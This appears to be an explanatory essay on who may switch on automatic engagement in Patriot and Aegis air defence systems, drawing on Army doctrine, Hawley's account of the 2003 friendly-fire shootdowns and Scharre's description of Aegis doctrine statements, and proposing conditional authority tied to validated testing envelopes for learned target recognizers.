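# Who may switch on automatic engagement: command authority, operating conditions and learned target recognizers

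## Engagement modes, command levels and tested conditions

Some weapons can detect a target, match it against set criteria and fire without a human decision on each shot. Air defence systems are the familiar example, because an incoming missile may leave a crew very little time to act. These systems can also run with a person ordering every launch. Patriot, the U.S. Army's truck-mounted missile system, and Aegis, which the U.S. Navy carries on its warships, offer both modes. Armed forces restrict who may choose between them.

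Many people believe that the decision to switch on automatic engagement belongs to senior commanders. If that were right, it would suggest a policy for newer weapons that use machine learning to recognize targets. Senior commanders would control automatic fire, and a junior commander could use it only where tests have shown that the software works. Evaluating this policy requires some terms from air defence and testing.

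### One track, from detection to firing

*U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020) divides the work into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. An object that a radar has just detected is only of possible military interest. The radar records its successive positions, and the object becomes a track. Classification then determines what type of object it is (a cruise missile, for example), discrimination separates real objects from decoys, and identification determines whether it is friendly or hostile. Threat evaluation works out where the object is heading and when it will arrive, and weapons assignment pairs it with a launcher. After the launcher fires, the crew checks whether it needs to fire again.

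An engagement mode is a setting that determines which of these steps the weapon performs without human action. In manual mode, the operator picks the target and orders the launch. In semi-automatic mode, the software evaluates the threat and recommends an engagement, but the weapon does not fire unless a person orders it to. In automatic mode, the weapon fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it.

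The U.S. Army uses "manual" more loosely, both for picking a target by hand and for confirming a machine's recommendation. When the Army's manual restricts crews to "manual" engagement of aircraft, the software may therefore still have done everything except the final confirmation. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a U.S. delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. They also point to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's decision even when it is wrong. They raise a similar problem with automatic engagement, where an operator may veto a shot but has almost no time to do it. These problems make the two modes harder to distinguish in the operator's work than in the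 software.

The U.S. Army's manual is unclear about whether an operator must approve engagements before launch in automatic mode. Its chapter on battalions describes the system starting an engagement by itself when a reachable threat endangers a defended asset, but the same paragraph requires an operator to "validate engagements". This probably means that the operator monitors and may intervene, because requiring validation before launch would make automatic mode the same as semi-automatic mode. The manual also goes on to contrast automatic mode with a mode in which the operator must start the engagement, and its chapter on batteries describes automatic engagement as "subject to operator override". The operator can also destroy the missile after launch.

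Crews may engage aircraft, drones and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of shooting down their own side. For ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's emissions), the operator may choose either mode, and crews typically choose automatic because they have so little time to respond.

Time is only part of the explanation, because some targets are also easier to identify than others. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023), a ballistic missile follows a predictable path once its thrust ends, so a defender can compute where it will land. This flight profile also identifies it as a ballistic missile. Aircraft, drones and cruise missiles are harder to tell apart because they can fly much alike, and friend and enemy may own the same type of aircraft. American doctrine therefore already ties automatic fire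 to how reliably a weapon can identify what it is tracking, but it does so by class of target and doesn't account for weather or terrain.

Anti-radiation missiles fit this scheme badly. The U.S. Army warns that their flight paths can resemble those of ballistic missiles or fixed-wing aircraft. Patriot uses special logic to identify them, and operators set some of its parameters. If the software mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the aircraft would move from the group that always needs a human order to the group that may not need one. The safety of a rule that allows automatic fire against one class of target therefore depends on how accurately the system classifies targets.

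### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

An echelon is a level in the chain of command. In American ground-based air defence, the echelons run upward from team and platoon through battery, battalion and brigade to a command for the whole theatre. A battery has roughly 70 to 90 soldiers, and a Patriot battalion has four firing batteries. Army officers command the soldiers at every echelon, but the area air defence commander controls their fire. The theatre's joint force commander appoints this officer, who usually also commands the joint air forces. Regional and sector commanders may serve under the area air defence commander.

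Before any of these people handle a weapon, the Pentagon and the legal departments of the armed services decide whether to approve it for service, under rules that include the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh describe the two main procedures as legal review and technical testing. A legal reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, which can then be included in training and in the orders that govern its use. This is one way a limit found in testing might reach a crew in the field.

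Mode authority is the right to order a weapon into a given engagement mode, which is separate from the right to order a single shot. U.S. Army doctrine lets the operator choose the mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, depending on the mission and the threat, but specifies the mode for aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. The passages on modes don't mention approval by a senior officer. This is some evidence against the common belief that a senior officer must approve the mode, although a unit's own procedures can be stricter than a general manual.

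The weapons control status is an order that tells a unit how sure it must be of a target before firing. The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated power, declares it for a particular area and time. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or on a higher order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. These definitions do not specify whether a person or the software starts the launch.

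Ordering a shot requires engagement authority, which starts with the joint force commander and is delegated down to a level that depends on the target. For most aircraft, the U.S. Army reports, it typically stays with the regional or sector commander. For ballistic missiles and small drones, it commonly goes to the battalion or lower. For rockets and mortar shells, it sits with the base's defence operations centre, or with a firing platoon if the unit is off base. Engagement authority does not determine who may order an engagement mode, or whether anyone may. For small drones, a junior commander may authorize the shot, but automatic mode may not be used.

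Whoever switches on automatic mode has in effect ordered, in advance, every shot that will meet the criteria, so the authority to set the mode includes the authority to shoot. Restricting who may order individual shots therefore does little if a force is careless about who may switch on automatic mode.

The U.S. Army's three "modes of control" (centralized, decentralized and autonomous) describe how a unit relates to its headquarters. They are unrelated to the engagement mode, although the name can mislead. "Autonomous operations" means that a unit has lost all communication with higher command.

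### Withheld authority and standing permission

A withheld authority is a power that a senior commander keeps and that subordinates must request. Centralized control is a clear example, since the firing unit must ask a higher echelon to authorize each engagement. A standing permission is authority that a senior commander gives in advance, for a subordinate to use while stated conditions hold. For example, the rule for lost communications gives the commander of the firing unit full responsibility for engagements, within the orders already in force, once voice, data link and text chat have all failed.

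Commanders write such arrangements into rules of engagement. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for U.S. military lawyers, describes these rules as commanders' tools for regulating the use of force, based on law, political objectives and the limits of the mission. In air defence, according to the U.S. Army, they cover the right of self-defence, the criteria for identifying a target, fire control orders, weapons control status, and the levels and modes of control. The level of control is the echelon that may authorize an engagement, and it can differ for ballistic missiles, drones, aeroplanes and helicopters. Commanders set a high level of control to withhold authority, or a low level with conditions attached to give standing permission.

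Commanders also move authority as the fighting changes. When the air threat is light, the U.S. Army expects engagement authority to stay with the regional or sector commander. When aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles attack together in large numbers, the area air defence commander may delegate authority over aircraft and cruise missiles in a specified area to a battalion task force, or to a battery operating independently. In an intense battle, authority can pass as far down as the leader of a team with a single vehicle-mounted launcher. According to the manual, decentralizing increases the risk of hitting friendly aircraft, and a commander who delegates authority remains responsible.

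Conditional delegation is therefore ordinary practice. But the conditions here concern the enemy's behaviour or the state of the radios, not whether the weapon's target classification can be trusted in that day's weather and terrain.

### What a test covers

That question becomes pressing with a learned recognizer, software that classifies targets using a model fitted to example data instead of hand-written rules. An engineer can read a hand-written rule about speed and altitude and see where it stops applying. A learned recognizer contains no written rule for "tank", so engineers have to find its limits by testing it.

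In a hypothetical example, a model picks out military vehicles in pictures from an aircraft's camera. Its testers fly over desert at midday in clear weather and find that it seldom mistakes a lorry for a tank. Visibility, light, background, viewing angle and the types of vehicle present are all operating conditions, which are features of the sensor, the target or the surroundings that affect how well a recognizer performs. The validated envelope is the set of operating conditions in which tests have shown the recognizer's error rates to be acceptable. In this example, the envelope covers clear air, midday sun, open sand, and vehicles and camera angles like those in the trials.

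The model might do just as well over wet farmland, or it might be useless. Being outside the envelope means only that the tests did not measure an error rate for those conditions. More testing can widen the envelope without any change to the software. Retraining the software may invalidate the old envelope, because the testers measured a different model. Whether an error rate is "acceptable" is a human judgement about consequences. An error rate that a commander would tolerate over empty desert may be intolerable beside a town.

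Firlej and Taeihagh, drawing largely on Pentagon reports from the 2010s, argue that no one can exhaustively test self-learning software, because its behaviour changes as it takes in new data during operation. This is a serious objection to any weapon that keeps learning in the field, but a weaker one to a model that its makers freeze before testing, since the model in use is the same one the testers measured. A frozen model will still meet more situations than anyone can try. An envelope confines its use to the situations that the tests represent, so no one has to guarantee how it will behave in every situation.

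### The conditional rule

The proposal combines the command device with the envelope. A senior echelon retains authority over automatic mode, but a junior commander may use it when listed conditions hold. In the desert example, the brigade commander would generally withhold automatic mode but give the battery commander standing permission to use it in clear daylight over open sand. If dust blows in or the search area shifts to farmland, that permission lapses and the battery commander must ask the brigade commander.

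For this to work, four things have to be in place:

1. **Conditions that can be written down.** "Clear weather" will not do until someone attaches a visibility distance to it. Air defence shows the standard to aim for: its criteria for calling an aircraft hostile include observable facts such as an attack on a defended asset or the lack of a proper friendly identification code.
2. **Someone who can see whether they hold.** A crew knows when its radios are dead, which is why the rule for lost communications is easy to apply. Visibility at the target, many kilometres from the commander who must judge it, is harder.
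3. **An answer in time.** Outside the listed conditions the junior commander has to ask, and an answer that arrives after the attack is a refusal. The U.S. Army accepts this for its short-range weapons, whose engagements cannot wait for approval to pass through the usual chain, and it delegates them to the lowest level. Where a weapon with a learned recognizer faces the same clock, withheld authority amounts to a ban.
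4. **A way to withdraw permission.** Air defence has several stop orders. "Hold fire" halts firing and, where technically possible, keeps missiles already in flight from intercepting. "Engage hold" blocks automatic engagement of one specified target. Both orders have to reach the unit. A permission that expires at a fixed hour, or at a line on the map, ends even when the radios are down.

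## Patriot: who orders automatic engagement

Patriot crews used automatic mode in combat in 1991 and 2003. The U.S. Army has published some of the rules they worked under, and these are a good test of the belief that only senior commanders may switch on automatic engagement.

### The control station and the commands above it

The crew of a Patriot battery operates its radar and up to eight launchers by remote control from one truck-mounted shelter, the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), this is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two display consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. One console operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

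The battalion has a similar shelter, the information and coordination central, where the U.S. Army places a tactical director and an assistant. The shelter has no radar, so its computer merges the tracks that the batteries report. Its crew resolves conflicts, for instance when one battery has identified an aircraft as hostile and another as friendly. The battalion can order a shot, but in semi-automatic mode the order appears as an alert on the battery's console, and the battery operator must acknowledge it and press the engage switch.

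A battalion generally works under an air defence brigade, which begins the planning, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997). Brigade and theatre headquarters mostly plan, while battalions and batteries conduct the engagements. A newer command network now enables the higher headquarters to control radars and sensors during a battle, although the U.S. Army expected in 2020 that battalions and batteries would generally continue to control them. Brigade and theatre commanders may also receive engagement authority if circumstances call for it.

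The Air Force has operational control of the Army's large air defence missiles, explains *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and other Army air defence systems for more than 35 years. This fits the usual arrangement, in which the area air defence commander also commands the joint air forces. An officer in a Patriot control station therefore answers to Army superiors for most things but often needs an Air Force controller's permission to shoot.

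### Who sets the mode

In 1987 the Army instructed operators in the control station to select automatic or semi-automatic mode "according to the TSOP", their unit's tactical standing operating procedure. The unit wrote this procedure beforehand, and it governed when operators used each mode.

Commanders normally issue such procedures, so the arrangement looks like a standing permission. The 1987 rule doesn't specify whether this is a battery or battalion procedure, or what conditions it should include, but it suggests that a general doesn't have to approve automatic mode each time.

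A general could still have decided what the standing procedure allowed. Hawley reports that when the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its tactical guidance barred units from using automatic mode. A crew that followed its standing procedure may have been allowed to use only one of the switch's two positions.

The battalion can engage targets automatically only if the battery is already in automatic mode and under centralized control. If the battery is in semi-automatic mode, a tactical director at the battalion's console cannot get automatic fire from it until the battery's setting changes.

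Senior commanders control automatic fire differently, through the weapons control status. In an area under "weapons hold", the system engages nothing automatically, although a crew can still fire manually at a hostile target. Under "tight" and "free", automatic fire follows the usual identification rules for each status. Commanders can apply a status to a particular block of airspace, such as an area where friendly aircraft refuel. An air commander can therefore use "weapons hold" to stop a battery's automatic fire across that block without knowing which mode the battery is using.

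The battalion can also influence automatic fire by loading identification criteria and sending them to all its batteries. In the 1987 version, Patriot's software scored each track. A track gained points for friendly indications, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor, and lost points for hostile ones, such as jamming or entering a prohibited zone. A valid reply to the most secure electronic identification query marked the aircraft as a friend regardless of its score. The crew could not change the value of each indication but could choose among sets of values for peacetime, heightened alert and war. Choosing the wartime set in automatic mode could change which aircraft the battery fired at.

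Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement. The Army preferred automatic identification, even when a higher headquarters held the authority to identify targets. So in semi-automatic engagement mode, the person who orders the shot usually starts with the software's identification of the target.

The Army's 2020 manual adds little about who sets the mode. Like the 1987 rule, its rule on modes leaves any choice to the operator and does not require a senior officer's approval. The public record on mode authority ends there. The unit's standing procedure matters most, but the 1987 manual refers crews to it without reproducing it. A brigade or theatre commander could use that procedure to reserve the decision to use automatic mode, and this would not appear in the manual.

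### Ballistic missiles and the move to automatic

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system that was briefly operational in the 1970s and was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would have accepted very high risks and few other objects would have been in the way. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of aircraft, where it is much more likely to misclassify an object.

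Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's normal mode. Hawley took part in studies from the late 1970s until the system entered service, and their results supported the view that automatic should not be the normal mode against ordinary aircraft. He calls the software "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army kept the mode partly because it was available and partly for certain Cold War emergencies.

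Ballistic missiles changed this. From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to intercept them, and in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley, who otherwise criticizes automatic mode, accepts that semi-automatic mode gives too little support for this task. There are too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one.

The 1987 manual contains a simple measure of that time, although its authors had aircraft in mind. For every threatening track, the computer calculates:

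*time to last launch = time until the target reaches the defended asset − flight time of the interceptor*

At zero, the battery must fire immediately or the target will reach the asset first. The operator's useful window opens a little earlier, when a launch first has a high chance of a kill. In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to examine the track, question it if there is reason to, and press the switch within that window. Any call to a higher headquarters takes time from the same window. The operator usually has more time against an aircraft than against a ballistic missile.

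Ballistic missiles are fast, so a crew has reason to want automatic mode against them. They also follow a predictable path, which gives the crew some reason to think the software will pick the right target. The Army's 2020 rule, which permits automatic mode on the single condition that the target is of the right class, reflects both considerations. The crew relies on the software's classification to know whether that condition is met.

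Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to classification and identification errors while crews were using automatic mode. No one was hit, and the Army came home pleased with Patriot. Hawley says success against Scuds led the Army to rely on automatic mode generally, but he does not identify an order or officer behind this. By 1992 he was warning the developers of the system and its training to be careful with automatic mode, but he "got nowhere".

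### The Tornado and the F/A-18

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007; MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around its users). In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

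Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and the rules then in force permitted a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode but doesn't say who had chosen that mode.

After the Tornado was lost, batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second look before the system fired.

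A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of the flight and, with no ballistic missile to find, homed on the F/A-18.

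Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He doesn't say who had set that mode. On his account, the director, who effectively ordered the shot, was at a higher echelon than the battery crews and lacked information available in the batteries' own control stations.

The standby rule had changed what it meant to order a launcher to "ready", a word that used to describe only the launcher's state. With launchers on standby and the mode still on automatic, returning one to ready authorized it to fire at whatever the software had already selected. Commanders had added a human decision to the sequence, but the person making it did not realize that it authorized firing.

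They could have ordered the batteries into semi-automatic mode instead. Readying the launchers would then not have started an engagement, because a person would still have had to order it. But this would have weakened the defence against real ballistic missiles, if Hawley is right about how much automation those engagements need. Standby was an attempt to keep the speed of automatic mode and add a human check.

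A ban on automatic fire against aircraft would also have failed to protect either crew, because both engagements began with a track that the software classified as a missile. The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where only the F/A-18 was flying. Those are the two classes for which the Army's 2020 manual allows automatic engagement.

The Air Force responded to the F/A-18's loss by withdrawing all engagement authority from Patriot units, including the authority to fire in self-defence. From then on, a battery could fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorized the shot. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because the request and the answer will often take longer than the engagement allows. He thinks the order removed Patriot from combat. No Patriot unit fired again in that campaign, and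 by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the shot. It found that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after the missile left the launcher. Hawley disagrees and accuses the board of hindsight. He argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system. It is odd to blame the director for failing to stop the shot if the director had never meant to order it.

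### Crews as supervisors

The shootdowns worried Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. He asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when its work consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent much of 2004 on the question, reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

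They traced the problem to decisions that the Army and its contractors had taken years before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew, with little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. As the Army added automation over 25 years, operators became supervisors of a machine that did most of the work. Their training changed much less. It emphasized drills such as setting up the equipment, and crews who were good at drills believed they were ready for combat. Patriot units also had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

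Hawley objects to this trust not only because the software sometimes made mistakes, but also because people who watch a reliable machine for hours stop checking it carefully. They also lose practice at the work it has taken over, so when it fails they need time to understand what is happening, and in air defence they have only seconds. Patriot made this worse because its automatic mode gave operators few ways to steer an engagement short of stopping it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew has a formal veto.

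Nearly everyone who examined the shootdowns called for better crew training. The Army board thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley's team recommended developing more expert crews and redesigning the division of work between people and software. A month after the team reported, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions. Hawley quotes its recommendations to move Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and to train crews on confusing scenarios with surprises they hadn't been briefed on.

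The Army adopted part of this. It added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But in 2017 he found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

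These tests are weaker evidence against training than they first appear. Hawley followed one unit from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 as it prepared for and took part in a trial of new Patriot software. The unit completed its scheduled training without reaching its performance goals, and mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too common in the trial. The training this unit received failed, but a crew with years of demanding practice might do much better, and the Army had not tried that.

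In 2007 Hawley recommended better training with some confidence. Ten years later he was no longer sure what adequate training would mean for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He would still keep automatic mode, because a crew could not keep up with a mass attack by ballistic missiles. He wants crews to build their trust in it slowly, by learning from experience when it works and when it needs watching.

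His account may be biased, because he had warned the Army before the war and the shootdowns vindicated him. Outsiders also cannot check some of the phrases he quotes about Patriot's culture and training, which come from classified inquiry reports. The sequence of events in the F/A-18 case is still specific enough to be useful. His view of why crews behaved as they did is an expert's judgement, supported by research on automation in other fields.

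### What the Army permits now

According to the most recent account, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, although the system still has it. If this is correct, the common belief about senior commanders is wrong, because even they could not ordinarily order a mode that the Army would have ruled out for everyone.

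This statement warrants caution. The Congressional Research Service credits its description of Patriot to Janes, a defence intelligence company, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, and does not cite an Army order or a date. The Army's 2020 manual still described crews as typically choosing automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and Hawley considers semi-automatic mode inadequate for that purpose. The Army may have changed its practice after 2020. A restriction on engaging aircraft may also have been misreported as a general ban.

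The Congressional Research Service notes that wars in Iran and Ukraine have renewed interest in Patriot in Congress. Its briefing covers cost, supply and the demand for interceptors, but not which mode crews have used in either war. It therefore doesn't show whether the ban holds under a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have most reason to want automatic fire.

Accounts also conflict on who may authorize a shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot engagement. In 2020 the Army said that authority to engage ballistic missiles commonly belonged to the battalion or a lower echelon. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* agrees with the Army at least on speed, saying that the rules of engagement let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but treat aircraft and cruise missiles differently because they are slower. It argues that the rules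 for aircraft and cruise missiles will have to allow faster responses too, and expects software that better distinguishes threats to help make this possible.

### Whether a senior officer would have known more

A higher headquarters has information that a battery lacks. The battalion compares tracks from several radars, and an Air Force controller should know better than the battery where friendly aircraft are flying. When the target is slow and the radio works, these are good reasons to let the higher headquarters decide.

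Hawley's account of 2003 gives less support to the idea that higher echelons also had better judgement. The Army's assignment practices tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in both the battery's and the battalion's shelters, and rank and echelon would not have made up for their inexperience. In the F/A-18 case, the battalion's involvement triggered the launch.

After the war the Army planned a fire coordination centre in the battalion's command post that might take over the decision to fire. It was similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. People in the air defence branch had come to accept that two soldiers in a van were no longer enough. The Army had to show that the new centre gave its crew a better understanding of the battle and that the crew could decide in time. It included the centre in the 2006 trial, but Hawley warned that the results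 could provide little evidence of the idea's value because the test unit was poorly prepared.

An officer approving a mode, unlike one approving a shot, can do it hours or days ahead and ask questions first. The most important question would have been how often Patriot's software mistook an aircraft for a missile. The Army had evidence on this before 2003. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, and that upgrades had not fully fixed the problem. The findings had also not been incorporated into crew training or the units' tactical standing operating procedures.

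The 1987 manual told operators to follow those procedures when choosing between automatic and semi-automatic mode. A brigade commander who relied on the same procedures to approve automatic mode would have known no more about the software's errors than the crew did. The best argument for involving such a commander is that a brigade headquarters could have demanded the test reports, which a lieutenant in a control station could hardly have done. Hawley writes that users either never learned of the problem or did little about it, but he doesn't give their ranks.

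## Aegis: doctrine statements and the auto-special setting

On a U.S. Navy ship with the Aegis combat system, the crew writes the rules for automatic fire, and the captain approves them and decides when they take effect. Patriot crews instead choose between modes with rules that engineers wrote years earlier.

Aegis connects a ship's radar to its missiles, guns and other weapons. According to Young's *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (1992), the Navy first deployed it in 1983 on a new class of guided-missile cruiser. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) appears to give the most detailed public account of who controls its automatic fire. Scharre, a defence analyst, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia, interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, and watched a crew fire simulated missiles.

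### How a doctrine statement works

A computer called Command and Decision controls the ship's radar and weapons, following rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Each rule, or doctrine statement, contains criteria for a track (such as speed, height, bearing, range and identity), an action to take when a track meets them, and a degree of automation.

Scharre describes four Aegis settings. In manual, people carry out the engagement themselves. Under Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, and under Auto SM it works out more. Both require a person to act before the ship fires, so Auto SM is semi-automatic despite its name. Under auto-special, the computer fires at any track that matches the doctrine statement unless a person stops it.

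A crew can combine these settings. In Scharre's example, one statement applies Auto SM to aircraft while another applies auto-special to cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The ship as a whole is then in neither automatic nor semi-automatic mode, so who may switch on automatic engagement depends on who may activate each statement. The Army, by contrast, restricts its crews to manual engagement of cruise missiles. One likely reason for the difference is that a ship far out at sea has few friendly aircraft flying low towards it, unless it is escorting an aircraft carrier.

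The statement below is invented, and real ones are probably more complicated. It tells the ship to engage, under auto-special, any track that meets all five criteria.

| Criterion | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed above 240 metres per second | 290: met | 260: met |
| Height below 100 metres | 15: met | 80: met |
| Bearing between 030° and 120° | 075°: met | 090°: met |
| Range under 40 kilometres | 28: met | 31: met |
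| Identity other than "friend" | Unknown: met | Friend: not met |

Track A meets every criterion, so the computer assigns a missile to it and fires. Under Auto SM, the computer would perform most of the same steps, then wait for someone to order the launch. Track B is a friendly jet flying low and fast. It meets every criterion except identity, because its transponder has answered the ship's electronic query, so the computer does not fire. The crew can still handle the track manually, and another doctrine statement might cover it.

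Now suppose the jet's reply never reaches the computer. The track's identity changes from "friend" to "unknown", it meets all five criteria, and the ship fires at a friendly aircraft. The statement is unchanged, and the computer has applied it correctly. The captain controls the criteria, but equipment errors can still make a track appear to meet them.

The example also shows why a captain might want auto-special. Track A would reach the ship in about 97 seconds. Scharre timed a simulated manual engagement at well under a minute, so a good crew could probably handle one such missile by hand. Engaging four one after another, at 50 seconds each, would take 200 seconds. Galluch points out that the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters and shooting at small boats when the missiles arrive. He wants a person involved in each shot for as long as possible, but accepts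 that "there comes a time when you can get overwhelmed."

### The captain and the tactical action officer

Work on the statements begins months before a deployment. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis form a doctrine review board. The board considers the ship's likely missions and the intelligence on the region, then recommends statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ.

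The captain approves the statements and can activate them one at a time or in packages. Crews generally sort them into non-saturation doctrine, for when they have time to examine each threat, and saturation doctrine, for when they don't. Galluch groups his statements so that one button activates them all in a very large attack. He would not normally sail with any weapons doctrine active unless he expected a fight, and he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with none active.

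According to Scharre, only the captain has the authority to activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that authority in advance to the tactical action officer, who directs the watch in the ship's combat information centre, but must do so in writing as part of official orders. The officer needs such an order to activate auto-special alone, and must stay within the limits it sets. This is a standing permission, and both the captain and the officer are on the ship.

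On this account, the Navy does not reserve auto-special for admirals. The common belief about senior commanders is still partly right, because a ship's captain is fairly senior. A destroyer captain usually holds a rank equivalent to an Army lieutenant colonel, and a cruiser captain one equivalent to a colonel. Army officers of those ranks command battalions and brigades and are rarely in the shelter when a battery fires, while a ship's captain is a few steps from the console.

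Scharre thinks this matters because of the experience it brings. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three other Aegis ships, before he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown of 2003.

This account relies heavily on one officer who ran the Navy's Aegis training. It describes general practice, but a fleet commander could forbid auto-special for a particular operation without outsiders knowing.

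Ballistic missiles are a partial exception. Williams (2011), in *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*, writes that the ship's captain may hold engagement authority because the ship may have only seconds to fire, or that strategic considerations may keep that authority at the highest level. Williams, a vice admiral, traces the Navy's interest in the question to July 2009, when North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles over a weekend. The Pentagon had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile heading for the United States, but none for shorter-range missiles aimed at anyone else.

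Williams is writing about who may authorize an engagement, not who may switch on an automatic mode. But a captain who needs a senior commander's permission for each shot at a ballistic missile can't properly activate auto-special against such missiles.

### The firing key and the test on arrival

Even with a doctrine statement active, an Aegis ship cannot launch a missile unless its Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout operated by a key, is turned to green. When the key is out or turned to red, the weapons cannot receive the voltage they need to fire.

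In the demonstration that Scharre watched, the tactical action officer turned the key to green on Galluch's order and back to red after the launch, even with auto-special active. The computer fired within seconds of the key turning green. In the last run, the crew let the computer launch a missile and then destroyed the missile in flight.

With auto-special active, turning the key has the same effect as returning a Patriot launcher to "ready" had in 2003, but the Aegis crew knew this and had practised it. In a mass attack the crew would presumably leave the key at green, since turning it for every missile would waste the time that auto-special saves. The key protects well against accidents on a quiet day, but probably less well in a mass attack, which is the situation captains keep auto-special for.

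The key also lets a crew test its doctrine safely where it will use it. When a ship arrives in a region, the crew activates the statements with the weapons disabled and watches whether any local traffic would make the ship fire. This is close to checking a validated envelope on the spot. If a statement matches a scheduled airliner in the Gulf, for example, the crew can send it back to the review board.

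The test covers only the aircraft and ships that happen to pass, and in peacetime none of them is an enemy. Scharre stresses this limit. He credits the Aegis community with learning constantly from daily use, but doubts that anyone can learn about war in the same way before it starts.

The test also doesn't show how the radar will perform in all conditions. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, explains that temperature, humidity, wind and sea state change how radar energy travels. Across twenty of the Navy's live-fire exercises, the range at which the main Aegis radar began to track a target varied by up to a factor of three to four. Some conditions create false contacts, and refraction can make a target appear to change direction. A doctrine statement that depends on range or bearing will therefore work differently as conditions change.

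The Navy knew about these atmospheric effects long before it acted on them. By 2001 it had tested small rockets and helicopter sensors that measured the atmosphere around a ship, and the units that tried them were enthusiastic. Yet Filipoff could find almost no sign of them in the fleet when he wrote about two years after the 2016 missile attacks on American warships in the Red Sea. After those attacks, the Navy's surface warfare centre acknowledged that its best understanding of these effects had come from computer simulations and from exercises off Virginia and Southern California. It updated the doctrine for Aegis and for the radar to reflect what it had learned. Filipoff asks whether the Navy has doctrine statements suited to the Baltic or the South China Sea, where it hasn't had a similar experience to learn from.

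The Navy had identified the operating conditions that mattered and had instruments to measure them, but its ships sailed without the instruments. This is a problem for any rule that sets a weapon's mode according to its surroundings.

### Battle orders as a table of modes

A captain uses written battle orders to tell the crew how to fight the ship. The Navy has advised captains to use them to choose equipment modes, plan responses to particular threats, and allow for equipment in poor condition. Battle orders also set out how much latitude the tactical action officer has to release weapons, so the officer's powers vary from ship to ship.

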